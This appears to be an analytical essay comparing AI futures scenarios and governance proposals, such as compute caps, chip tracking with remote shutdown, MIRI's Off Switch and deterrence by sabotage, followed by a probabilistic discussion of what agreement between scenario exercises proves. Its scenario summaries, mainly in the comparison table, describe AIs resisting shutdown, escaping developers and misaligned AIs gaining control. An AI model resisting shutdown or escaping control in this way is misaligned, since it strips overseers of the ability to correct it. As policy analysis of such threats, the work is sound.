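In both sets of futures, the leading companies try to build more general and more autonomous AI, and the futures differ in how far the companies get and who benefits. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, questions that direction in *AI Pathways* (2025) and describes two alternatives.

In the Tool AI pathway, developers focus on AI that helps people with particular tasks, such as designing a drug or checking a proof, and avoid building general agents that pursue goals on their own. A tool like this could be superhuman at its task without being able to run a company or plan an escape. The other pathway is d/acc, the programmer Vitalik Buterin's term for speeding up defensive, decentralised technologies. Its supporters want better vaccines, safer software and widely shared AI, so that nobody needs to trust one powerful developer or government.

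Tool AI would avoid much of the danger in *AI 2027*, where a general agent designs its own successor, but agents are worth a lot of money. Britain's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI use outside tools. *AI Scenarios 2030* reports that, between December 2024 and July 2025, the institute found a growing number of new finance interfaces that gave AI more autonomy, including the power to transfer assets and trade. If customers keep buying agents, the Tool AI pathway requires somebody to stop companies from selling them, which would take much of the same enforcement as a treaty.

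d/acc depends on whether defence can keep up with attack when everyone has powerful AI. The British scenarios include both outcomes. In Slow Burn, AI finds and repairs software flaws quickly enough to contain most attacks. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but powerful models are much more widely available and attackers are generally ahead.

Supporters of d/acc hope for wide access and strong security together, but no British scenario has high scores for both. The Centre for Future Generations left out almost the same combination when it excluded powerful open models without large-scale misuse. The future these supporters hope for is therefore missing from both sets, but its absence isn't evidence that d/acc would fail.

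### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. The comparison still implies that AI is important, since electricity changed almost everything.

Their best argument separates three things that people often confuse: better AI methods, useful products, and changes in how people work. Methods can improve very quickly. Products take longer because they have to be reliable, especially where a mistake could kill someone. Changing how people work is slowest, because companies have to reorganise and laws have to change. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around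 many small motors.

The same argument counts against a takeoff. Much of what people know about running a hospital was never written down, so an AI can't learn it just by thinking faster in a data centre. Developers have to try the AI in real hospitals, and concern for patients limits how quickly they can experiment, so even a brilliant AI would spend years learning what works.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. *AI Scenarios 2030* cites British statistics showing that about one in four firms uses AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of the employees in those firms use it. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Consumers have adopted AI much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release and 800 million by October 2025, growing more than four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions did from the same level. But this growth doesn't refute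 their argument, because opening a chatbot is easier than reorganising a firm around one.

A more serious objection is that a takeoff may not need the wider economy. In *AI 2027*, most of the takeoff happens inside one company that uses its own AI for research. The company doesn't have to persuade cautious customers, and it can test much of the AI's code automatically, so slow adoption in hospitals would hardly delay the takeoff.

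Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a second claim, that intelligence doesn't automatically give an AI power. They think an AI's power depends on the access people give it, and that companies can control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. Readers who expect a superintelligence to get around those methods will reject the claim. This disagreement matters more than the one about how quickly offices adopt chatbots.

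It also explains the disagreement about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on who may build advanced AI, because such rules concentrate power in a few companies and can fail completely after a single leak. Licensed utopia is meant as a good ending, but it illustrates both problems. Many people in the story worry about the licensed companies' power, and blackmailers get two researchers to reveal important algorithms.

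Instead, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from AI and recover from it. Better software security, for instance, helps against both human and AI attackers, and it's worth having even if AI progress stalls. That is a strong argument for building resilience whatever one expects from AI, but a weaker argument against restrictions, because resilience works best when people can learn from one accident before the next, and nobody could do that if the first serious failure were an AI takeover.

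Slow Burn is the British scenario closest to this view. In it, firms adopt AI at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century, but AI progress has also slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if the technology improves rapidly. The British scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption. *AI Scenarios 2030* acknowledges that high capability and low adoption could occur together, but none of its scenarios combines them.

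### What a whole set can show

One of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings is a war between the United States and China. This doesn't mean the chance of war is 10%, because the Centre deliberately made the endings different from one another. It considered assigning probabilities and decided against it. The British officials treated probabilities as outside the scope of their work.

The Centre for Future Generations concludes that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", but a set of scenarios without probabilities can't support a claim about what is likely. The claim could still be true, and the Centre offers real-world evidence for it that doesn't depend on the scenarios, such as a company that asks its teams to prove AI can't do a job before they hire someone.

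A feature that appears in every future is more interesting than a difference between two of them. If governments struggle to inspect data centres whether AI progress is fast or slow, the difficulty probably doesn't depend on that speed, at least in the authors' understanding of the world. It may still depend on something they kept the same in every future, so it matters whether the method allowed a future without the feature.

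Several findings in *AI Scenarios 2030* look weaker after this check. It reports that AI will keep improving, but even the lowest capability score describes AI much better than today's. It also reports that global competition will continue, but competition continues even at the highest cooperation score. A third finding, that a few companies will keep dominating advanced AI, doesn't hold in every scenario, since in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

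The finding that barriers to adoption exist in every future holds up better. The highest adoption score describes AI embedded throughout the economy, so the authors could have written a future with almost no barriers, but even in Take-Off a shortage of compute limits some uses. This choice is some evidence of what the authors and their experts believe, though it is still one group's judgement applied to five scenarios.

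The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* claims that, across its scenarios, change is rapid however capable AI turns out to be, while regulation takes years. This claim matters more for enforcement, and it fits most of the stories. In Decentralised mayhem, governments ban the publication of powerful models only after hackers have spread one. In Take-off, they start retraining programmes for jobs that AI may be able to do within a year.

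A bright winter fits badly because progress stalls, most people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI seems like just another tool. This ending's scenario, Plateau, even assumes from the start that businesses will need years to adopt AI in complex work. Licensed utopia is also a partial exception. Its governments are too slow to help displaced workers, but after 2031 they decide together how capable AI may become, and companies have to wait for them.

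In the stories where regulation does lag, the authors often assumed the lag or something close to it. Take-off starts from the assumption that governments support their leading companies and put speed ahead of safety, and Arms race from the assumption that nobody can verify what anyone else is doing. In Diplomacy, governments cooperate only after a crisis because the starting assumptions include a crisis that prompts them to. Whether there would be a binding international agreement was also one of the nine yes-or-no questions, so the authors had decided the answer for each future before they wrote it.

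The better evidence for the claim comes from outside the scenarios. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, and AI changed a great deal in that time. To test the claim with scenarios, the authors would have to treat the speed of regulation as uncertain and write some futures in which governments act quickly. If the rules still came too late in those futures, slow lawmaking couldn't be the whole explanation.

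## Do the exercises reach the same governance and enforcement outcomes?

Most of the exercises contain a race to build advanced AI, and many of their better endings contain an agreement to limit it. It would be easy to conclude that the exercises agree about what governments should do. But that conclusion runs together five separate claims:

1. A race occurs.
2. Racing raises the risk of catastrophe.
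3. A good ending needs coordination, meaning that rivals accept limits each of them might prefer to break.
4. Coordination will happen.
5. Governments should try to bring it about.

People can agree on any one of these claims and still disagree about the next.

Someone can expect a race without fearing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hands-off camp that opposes testing requirements for American AI companies because such requirements might let China win. The camp also believes that AI helps defenders more than attackers, in which case hurrying would do little harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this view is badly wrong.

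Racing can also be dangerous even if coordination isn't the only way to survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive very powerful AI, and only one is a worldwide ban. In the other three, scientific barriers stop progress, the AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any AIs that would destroy it. A race leaves developers less time to work on the last two, but either could still happen.

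An agreement may be necessary and still be unlikely. Cappelen and colleagues point out that people would first have to agree that AI threatens their existence. Even then, many of them would profit from building AI, and nobody can stop a race alone. Participants in a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign even a modest AI treaty by 2030.

An agreement can happen and still be a bad idea. The treaty in the race ending of *AI 2027* puts misaligned AIs in charge. Tom Davidson objects to *AI 2040* because a deal that collapses could leave the world worse off than no deal. Someone who thinks a good ending needs coordination could therefore still oppose that particular attempt. People can also recommend a deal they don't expect to happen, as the AI Futures Project does.

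### A cap on training, enforced through chips

The 2023 workshop lasted two days and brought together about 20 forecasters and AI specialists. Metaculus ran it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had recently called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in the speed of takeoff, the number of leading AI systems and how far companies and countries cooperated.

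Two of the four scenarios end badly. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand over more and more decisions to AIs until the human population starts to fall, though few people know it. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses its AI to build better AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030. In "Gatekeeper", a multinational organisation owns the only superintelligence, which helps stop anyone from building a rival. In "The Pause Perdures", society decides to stop AI development at roughly the level of GPT-5, a model that did not yet exist.

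A group of participants wrote a story about how that pause might come about. In it, terrorists use an AI in 2026 to hack politicians' email and cameras for blackmail material, and to fake more of it. Politicians resign, some kill themselves and one is assassinated. Governments decide to act because of the scandal, and America proposes a treaty banning training runs that use more than about 10²⁸ computing operations. China resists at first but joins because its access to AI chips depends on taking part.

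America then uses its control of the supply chain, with help from Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, to require security features in the chips. These features show where each chip is and what it is doing, and allow someone to switch it off remotely. A country that broke the treaty could therefore lose access to new chips and the use of those it already had.

The offer works only if China needs the chips badly. In the story, China is at least five years behind and fails to match even GPT-4, whereas in *AI 2027* the gap is only two months. If China were nearly level, or could make enough chips of its own, it would have much less reason to sign. The participants suggested that America might instead succeed in "boxing" China in without a treaty, which would be a very different kind of enforcement.

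Their forecasts don't support the story either. The 16% forecast was for a treaty that only made each country's large training runs visible to the other. A treaty that also capped those runs would be even less likely. They gave a 7% chance that anyone would enforce usage-tracking software on chips by 2028. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and Metaculus warns against treating the numbers as authoritative.

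The participants did agree with the story that a disaster would make regulation more likely. They put the chance of American limits on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and 10% otherwise. To count as moderate, a catastrophe only had to make a senior official of a major power express concern in public, and they thought one was 80% likely by 2030.

### MIRI's off switch

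*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher are on a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, that works on how governments could stop AI development. They expect superintelligence built soon to lead to human extinction by default, and think learning to align it could take decades.

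They therefore favour a Halt, a worldwide ban on developing and using the most advanced AI until people know how to do it safely. They acknowledge that governments don't have the will for this yet. For now, they propose an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to impose a Halt if governments decide to. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone could still want such a switch, for example to shut down an AI that had escaped from its developer.

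A Halt might begin with an emergency response, followed by a pause of months or years and then a moratorium that could last decades. America could pause alone and use the time to negotiate if it had a large lead, but with a small lead it would need China to pause too.

The other three responses are a US National Project, in which the American government races to build superintelligence and control it; Light-Touch, in which companies carry on much as they do now; and Threat of Sabotage, in which countries slow each other down by threatening to damage each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher rate all four on the dangers they care about:

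| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings mostly follow from the descriptions of each response, and the Halt described is one that works. The difficulty of achieving a Halt is listed as a drawback, but it doesn't raise any of the ratings. If an attempt had a 10% chance of success and the world otherwise stayed with Light-Touch, anyone attempting a Halt would still mostly face the risks in the Light-Touch row. The table therefore makes the attempt look safer than it is, though it could still be worthwhile.

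Barnett and Scher mention the treaty against biological weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as partial precedents. They admit that neither is very close. Countries gave up fairly modest short-term benefits in those cases, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful right up to the point where its development has to stop.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI later drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous AI research, while people kept using today's safe applications. The limits on research go beyond the 2023 story. They matter because better algorithms need less compute, so a fixed cap on training would allow more capable AIs every year.

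### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang don't think a voluntary halt would work. They argue that armies want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, such as hacking, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of cheating and keep developing AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence instead. A country that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate them all. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and a government that expects to be stopped won't try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argues that it already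 describes relations between the great powers.

The rivals would begin by spying. They could then secretly corrupt the training data, so that the finished AI was disappointing, or openly attack the data centre's cooling and power supply. Missiles and threats against other targets would come last. Burying the data centre wouldn't give much protection, because hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. A buried data centre would also take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

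Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They also want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check where the chips went, and the chips could report their location and shut down in the wrong country.

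Sabotage works only under conditions that are hard to meet. Barnett and Scher note that the leading projects would need security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in rival governments. The rivals would also have to notice a rush to build superintelligence and stop it before it succeeded. Milder forms of sabotage are cheaper and safer than bombing, so a government would be more willing to use them, but they can't deter anyone if the victim mistakes them for technical faults.

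This strategy shares some features with a treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest inspections, joint off switches and AI inspectors that could check a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets. Barnett and Scher expect that a stable version might end up resembling their Off Switch. The objection to a halt therefore applies mainly to an unverified one. The remaining disputes are whether countries need to consent to the limits, and whether a violation should lead to a penalty they agreed on beforehand or to an attack.

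### One American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) proposed a US-led project a year before *AI 2027* appeared. Barnett and Scher based their US National Project on that proposal and on ideas from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

In their version, the government first helps companies protect their AI from theft and restricts exports. It then becomes heavily involved in development and uses AIs to speed up AI research. If the resulting superintelligence is aligned, America gains a decisive advantage over every other country. It can then shut down competing projects and possibly force other governments into an international system that it leads. Enforcement would be very strong, and one country would decide the rules.

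According to critics who call the strategy reckless, America would have to stay ahead, prevent theft, avoid a war, build an aligned AI, turn its lead into lasting power and stop its own officials from abusing that power. These critics admit that they may have misrepresented other people's ideas, but a supporter of the strategy would need most of these things too. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows what success might look like.

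The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has also suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites could easily see such a site, that many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese citizens, and that China would respond before it succeeded. In *AI 2027*, China considers war but doesn't start one. Nobody knows how China would behave, and much of the dispute over a national project is therefore about that.

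### The exercises compared

The table has one row per exercise, plus one for the view that AI is a normal technology. "Who enforces" means whoever could stop a developer that refused to comply. If an exercise has several endings, the enforcement cells describe the one with the strongest enforcement. A question mark means the cell depends on inference or a second-hand account, or that the exercise leaves the point open.

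| Exercise | Starting assumptions | What triggers a decision | Who enforces | By what means | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Fast takeoff, misaligned AI, close race with China | A leaked safety memo | An AI that both sides' AIs build | Control of the world's AI chips | Extinction, or rule by a small committee |
| *AI 2027* variant | Closer American rivals, an AI that resists shutdown | A leaked memo, then the AI's escape | Governments, then a jointly built AI | Mass shutdown of compute, then new chips | Humanity survives and shares space with AIs |
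| *AI 2040* | America keeps making good decisions | Fear of losing control | America and China (?), later AIs | Inspections and threats to destroy compute | Aligned superintelligence around 2040 |
| Intelligence Rising | Companies tend to race, government attention is limited | Players' choices | Varies (?) | Regulation, agreements or force (?) | Varies |
| AI Futures Project's two games | One government is competent and worried | Its proposal for a pause | An American-led coalition (?) | An agreed pause (?) | Humans win one, AIs win the other |
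| RAND's robot insurgency | A rogue AI is already loose | A huge cyberattack | Nobody | Only proposals for shutdowns and counterattacks | None played out |
| Centre for Future Generations | Five different sets | An AI incident in "Diplomacy" | International inspectors and governments (?) | Licences and a capability limit | Ten endings, from broad prosperity to loss of control |
| British government | Six features with different scores | None | Washington, over access only (?) | Partnership with leading companies | Five futures, none with a verified treaty |
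| 2023 workshop | China is far behind and needs chips | Mass blackmail using AI | America and allied chip suppliers | A training cap and remote shutdown | A pause that still holds in 2030 |
| MIRI's Halt | Alignment may take decades | Political will, perhaps after an emergency | A US–China coalition (?) | Monitored chips, limits on training and research | A long halt, with the next step left open |
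| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals can see and damage each other's projects | A bid for dominance | Each great power | Sabotage, backed by inspections | A stand-off that is meant to be temporary |
| American project | America can keep its lead | A government decision to race (?) | America | Superior AI and export controls | An American-led order (?) |
| AI as normal technology | No takeoff | Ordinary harms and accidents (?) | Companies and existing regulators (?) | Audits, limited permissions, resilience | Gradual change |

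*AI 2040* has a detailed inspection system, but it gets a question mark because, as *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* argues, it has no procedure for making decisions. MIRI's proposal also doesn't specify whether America, a coalition or the UN Security Council would control the Off Switch.

### Where the agreement is real

When governments in these exercises monitor AI development closely, they usually monitor compute. They do so in the 2023 treaty, MIRI's Halt, *AI 2040* and the human-run stage of the *AI 2027* variant. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium but still want to know where every advanced chip is, and would like governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium.

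The scenarios agree on what to watch but not on what to do with the information. A list of data centres is useful both for inspecting them and for sabotaging them. Compute thresholds can also apply to different activities. In the 2023 story, training above 10²⁸ operations is banned. In Decentralised mayhem, one of the endings by Özcan and colleagues, governments set the threshold a hundred times lower, at 10²⁶, but ban only the open publication of models above it. Companies may still train larger models and sell access to them.

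The exercises also mostly treat the United States and China as the governments that matter. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander calls the other countries' part in the *AI 2040* deal a "nice gesture", because he thinks none of them, acting alone, can do much with AI. Under the deal, they become observers with little say in exchange for AI access and a share of the wealth.

But China's role varies widely. It is a partner in *AI 2040* and in MIRI's draft agreement, a reluctant customer in the 2023 story, an opponent capable of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the main rival in an American national project. An official who knew only that the exercises agree on China's importance wouldn't know whether to negotiate with it or treat it as an adversary.

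### Where the agreement fails

The exercises disagree most over whether to rely on treaties or deterrence. The 2023 story, MIRI and *AI 2040* need governments to accept limits, whereas MAIM only needs them to fear what their rivals would do. *AI 2040* also includes deterrence, since America and China agree to make their data centres vulnerable to each other. Combining the two requires both the trust to set up a treaty and the willingness to carry out a threat, so supporters of either approach have reasons to doubt it.

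The exercises also disagree about who should build superintelligence, if anyone should. In Gatekeeper, one international organisation owns it, and in an American project, one government does. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies to reach the frontier together. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence for a long time and leaves open whether a single international project should do so later. Spreading AI widely protects against a takeover by one group, but it gives inspectors more developers to watch.

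Another disagreement is whether to restrict AI or make society better able to withstand it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience. Barnett and Scher doubt it can be enough, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues add that water and power systems may go years without security updates, so an attacker with AI needs to find only one old flaw, though they accept that frequently updated software, such as a web browser, can hold up much better. Resilience might therefore work well for some dangers and badly for others, so a single answer for all of AI looks doubtful.

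The answer also depends on how capable AI becomes. In A bright winter, where progress stalls, better defences protect large companies and essential services, but in Decentralised mayhem, stronger AI overwhelms smaller organisations. In the Big AI scenario, restrictions on open models come largely from investors and fear of lawsuits. Enforcement can therefore come from outside government, though investors have little reason to restrict a profitable model that a company keeps private.

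The exercises differ on whether people or AIs should enforce the rules. MIRI's Halt relies on human institutions, partly because it stops people from building AIs that could replace those institutions. Hendrycks and colleagues would let an AI inspect a data centre, but governments would still decide how to respond. *AI 2040* eventually gives some of that power to aligned AIs. *AI 2027* goes furthest, with an AI that can enforce a treaty against the governments that signed it. Giving AIs more power over enforcement makes it harder for governments to cheat, but it also increases the harm if people are wrong to trust the AIs.

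Few of the exercises include probabilities for these outcomes. The 2023 participants gave 16% for a transparency treaty by 2030, and the AI Futures Project gives 5–20% for something like Plan A. These estimates are for very different events. Plan A requires far more of governments than a transparency treaty does, so giving it the same probability implies much more optimism about them. The forecasts are also three years apart. Hendrycks and colleagues give no number, but call mutual restraint under a voluntary moratorium "implausible".

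### Facts about chips, or a choice of authors?

Chips could explain much of the overlap. Anyone with access to a model can copy the file, and a researcher can remember an algorithm, but training a leading AI takes thousands of physical chips. Barnett and Scher give four reasons why governments can use chips to govern AI: large numbers of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, officials can count them, and a small number of companies make them. An author looking for something to inspect would probably choose chips independently.

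People with opposed aims choose the same target, which supports this explanation. MIRI wants to stop AI development and Hendrycks and colleagues want America to compete, so a shared policy goal can't explain why both would track chips. Some authors also list conditions under which controlling chips would work less well, which they would be less likely to do if they were only repeating a fashionable idea. Barnett and Scher warn that it would become less effective if algorithms needed much less compute, if developers spread training over many hidden sites, or if more countries made their own chips. Alexander makes a similar point about algorithms and *AI 2040*.

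The focus on America and China has a factual basis too. The leading developers are mostly in those countries, and the companies that design and make advanced chips are there or in places where one of the two has a lot of influence. A treaty without either country would leave out a large share of the AI it was meant to limit.

The rival explanation is that similar people wrote the exercises. People who expect AI to spread slowly have little reason to write about a takeoff, and those who think governments are helpless have little reason to design a treaty. The people who do write these exercises therefore tend to believe that superintelligence could come soon and that somebody could control it. A story about control needs something to control, and chips are the obvious choice. The comparison here adds to the problem, because an exercise that doesn't cover enforcement leaves the enforcement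 columns blank.

The authors also read and advise one another. Barnett and Scher cite *AI 2027* on how soon powerful AI might arrive, take one of their four responses from Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and base another closely on *Superintelligence Strategy*. The Centre for Future Generations sought feedback from the *AI 2027* team. The AI Futures Project lists wargames and experience at OpenAI among its sources for both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. In a broader review of AI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. They thank both Kokotajlo and Narayanan for comments, so this small group includes people who disagree.

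Who wrote these exercises, and for whom, may explain their focus on two countries better than chips do. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the controls in the 2023 story depend on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If control of the supply chain decided who mattered, these governments would have a bigger part in the negotiations. None of the exercises in the table comes from Beijing or Taipei. Most of the authors are American or European, and they write largely for officials in Washington, London and Brussels, who already think about AI as a contest with China.

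## How much agreement between exercises proves

Several exercises about AI end with governments keeping track of chips, and many contain a race that ends badly. It is natural to conclude that these things are likely, because different authors keep arriving at them. If X stands for an outcome of this kind, the argument is:

1. Several exercises reach X.
2. The exercises are independent, meaning that each could have come out differently from the others, given its authors, sources and assumptions.
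3. Independent exercises would rarely agree on X if X were false.
4. So X is probably true.

The same argument works well for witnesses. If two strangers describe the same getaway car, they probably saw it, because two people making it up would be unlikely to invent the same car. The argument is much weaker if they talked to each other before giving their statements.

### Five exercises that agree

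The following example, with illustrative numbers, shows how much depends on each premise. A reader initially gives X a 30% chance of being true, then finds that five exercises all report X. Each exercise had an 80% chance of reporting X if X is true and a 40% chance if X is false.

If the exercises are independent, these chances multiply:

- If X is true, all five report it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328.
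- If X is false, all five report it with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.010.

The agreement is therefore 32 times as likely if X is true as if it is false. Multiplying the reader's initial odds of 30 to 70 by 32 gives 960 to 70, or a probability of about 93%. A single exercise would only have doubled the odds, to 60 to 70, or about 46%.

The argument as stated leaves out how likely the reader thought X was beforehand. If the reader had started at 1% instead of 30%, the same agreement would have raised that probability to only about 24%, and X would still probably be false.

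An exercise that reports X is evidence for X only if it was less likely to report X in a world where X is false. A prescriptive scenario may include X because its writers want it, and they would have included it whether or not it was going to happen. If two of the five exercises are like this, only the other three are evidence, and they raise the probability of X to about 77%.

The third premise fails for an outcome as vague as governments "getting involved". If an exercise would report it 98% of the time when it is true and 95% of the time when it is false, agreement among all five independent exercises would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to only 33%.

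Choosing X only after comparing the exercises also weakens the premise. In the original example, a given false outcome has about a 1% chance of appearing in all five exercises, so someone who checked 100 false outcomes should expect to find about one that appears in all five.

### When the exercises share an assumption

Independence is usually the hardest premise to defend. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five authors share an assumption that makes their exercises report X whether or not it is true. Otherwise the exercises are independent, as before. The chance that all five report X is now:

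- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.328 = 0.664 if X is true.
- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.010 = 0.505 if X is false.

The agreement is only about 1.3 times as likely if X is true as if X is false. The odds rise from 30:70 to about 39:70, and the probability rises from 30% to about 36%. A single exercise that definitely didn't share the assumption would have raised the probability more, to 46%.

Even a small chance of a shared assumption makes a big difference:

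| Chance that a shared assumption makes all five report X | Probability of X after all five report it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 30% |

Independent exercises almost never all agree on something false. If there is a reasonable chance that five exercises share an assumption, that assumption is therefore the most likely reason they would all be wrong.

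Oddly, the case for X would be stronger if one exercise didn't report it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the exercises share an assumption that would make all five report X. If four report X and the fifth doesn't, they can't share that assumption. The reader can then treat the exercises as independent, and four reports out of five raise the probability of X to about 70%, almost twice as high as when all five agreed. The effect is this large only because the assumption in the example guarantees that every exercise reports X, whereas a real one might only make that result more likely.

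The example also treats the shared assumption as equally likely whether X is true or false. But people sometimes share an assumption because it is a well-known fact, for instance that only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Exercises that agree because of a shared fact may well be right, but the evidence is then that fact, which counts once however many exercises use it.

### What correlated estimates are worth

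Some exercises produce numbers, such as a date for superintelligence, and readers may want to average them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n estimates are equally reliable, and each has an error with variance σ². If the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

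σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. The two averages are equally precise when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A positive correlation means that when one estimate is too early, the others tend to be too early. When the correlation is zero, n estimates are worth n independent ones, but when it is one, they are worth only a single estimate because they all have the same error.

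Eight estimates with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.6) = 8 / 5.2, or about 1.5 independent estimates. Adding more hardly helps, because no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Two estimates with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 1.8, more than any number of estimates with a correlation of 0.6. Clemen and Winkler found that when sources depend on one another, the value of each additional one can fall very quickly. Someone who can pay for only one more exercise should therefore look for people likely to make different mistakes.

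The 0.6 is illustrative. To measure the real correlation, researchers would need a record of how wrong past estimates were, and nobody has one for takeoffs.

### Models that are all wrong in different ways

Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what agreement between simplified models proves. A mathematical model of a species leaves out nearly everything about real animals, so it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) suggested building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify other things differently. He called a result robust if all the models produced it, and took this agreement as evidence that the result was true.

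Levins's example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. Two models supported it, one with two kinds of environment and one with a continuous range. But both models calculated which population would do best without accounting for genetics, so evolution might never produce that population. Levins therefore added a model with a single gene that comes in two versions, and it also supported the claim.

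Levins also described an agreement he didn't trust. Two models implied that species with a higher natural growth rate have smaller populations on average. He traced this to the way a high growth rate, in both models, also made an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had intended that effect, and it might not be true of real animals. In the simpler model, adding deaths from outside predators could reverse the result.

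Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that Levins's method prevents the models from being independent, because it requires them to share an assumption. They also called robustness a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. For example, if one of the models were known to be true, anything they all implied would have to be true. But Levins designed his method for models he knew were false.

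In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Weisberg replied that a robust result gets some support even without a direct test. Lehtinen, another philosopher who defends robustness, thinks this support is indirect and doesn't make the result probable overall.

The objection is stronger for scenarios than for Levins's models. After a biologist chooses the assumptions, the equations determine the result, which may be a surprise. Scenario writers can choose the ending as well as the assumptions, so their agreement may only show that they made the same choice.

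### A test for the next agreeing result

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) argues that philosophers have put too much weight on independence. In his view, another agreeing result counts when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement.

His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains in water kept moving. The grains' unusual shape might have caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. Some vital force in living matter might also have caused it, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved as well. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued. Einstein's work in 1905 suggested that unseen molecules in the liquid were knocking the particles about, which would explain all of these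 results.

These experiments were far from independent. Most were nearly identical, and anyone who had seen several kinds of pollen move would expect the next kind to move too. But the mineral experiment was still valuable because the minerals should have stayed still if a vital force caused the motion.

Sometimes the rival explanation is right. Early electron microscope images showed bag-shaped structures in bacteria, but scientists found in further experiments that the structures appeared only when they prepared the samples in certain ways. More images of samples prepared the same way would have matched the first ones without revealing the problem.

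Schupbach also shows that a new result helps a lot if the rival explanation was plausible and fitted the earlier results well, but very little if hardly anyone believed that explanation beforehand.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the results come from models. An experiment can fail because of something nobody thought of, whereas a model contains only what its builders put into it. Tabletop exercises are in between, because the players can do things the designers didn't expect, but the designers still decide how the world responds.

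### The test applied to an imagined exercise

Four exercises might all end with governments monitoring AI chips either because chips are the most practical thing to monitor or because their writers picked up the habit from each other's work.

A fifth exercise could recruit twelve people who have inspected factories, fisheries or weapons stores but have read nothing about AI governance. The organisers would give them a neutral account of how companies build AI, covering chips, electricity, data, researchers, algorithms and money, and ask them to design a way to limit AI development. The inspectors would probably choose to monitor chips if that is the most practical option, and something else if the earlier exercises agreed only out of habit.

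With illustrative numbers, the result might change a reader's beliefs like this:

| Explanation of the earlier agreement | Belief before | Chance that the inspectors choose chips | Belief if they choose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are the most practical thing to monitor | 40% | 90% | 67% |
| The authors share a habit | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Something else | 20% | 50% | 19% |

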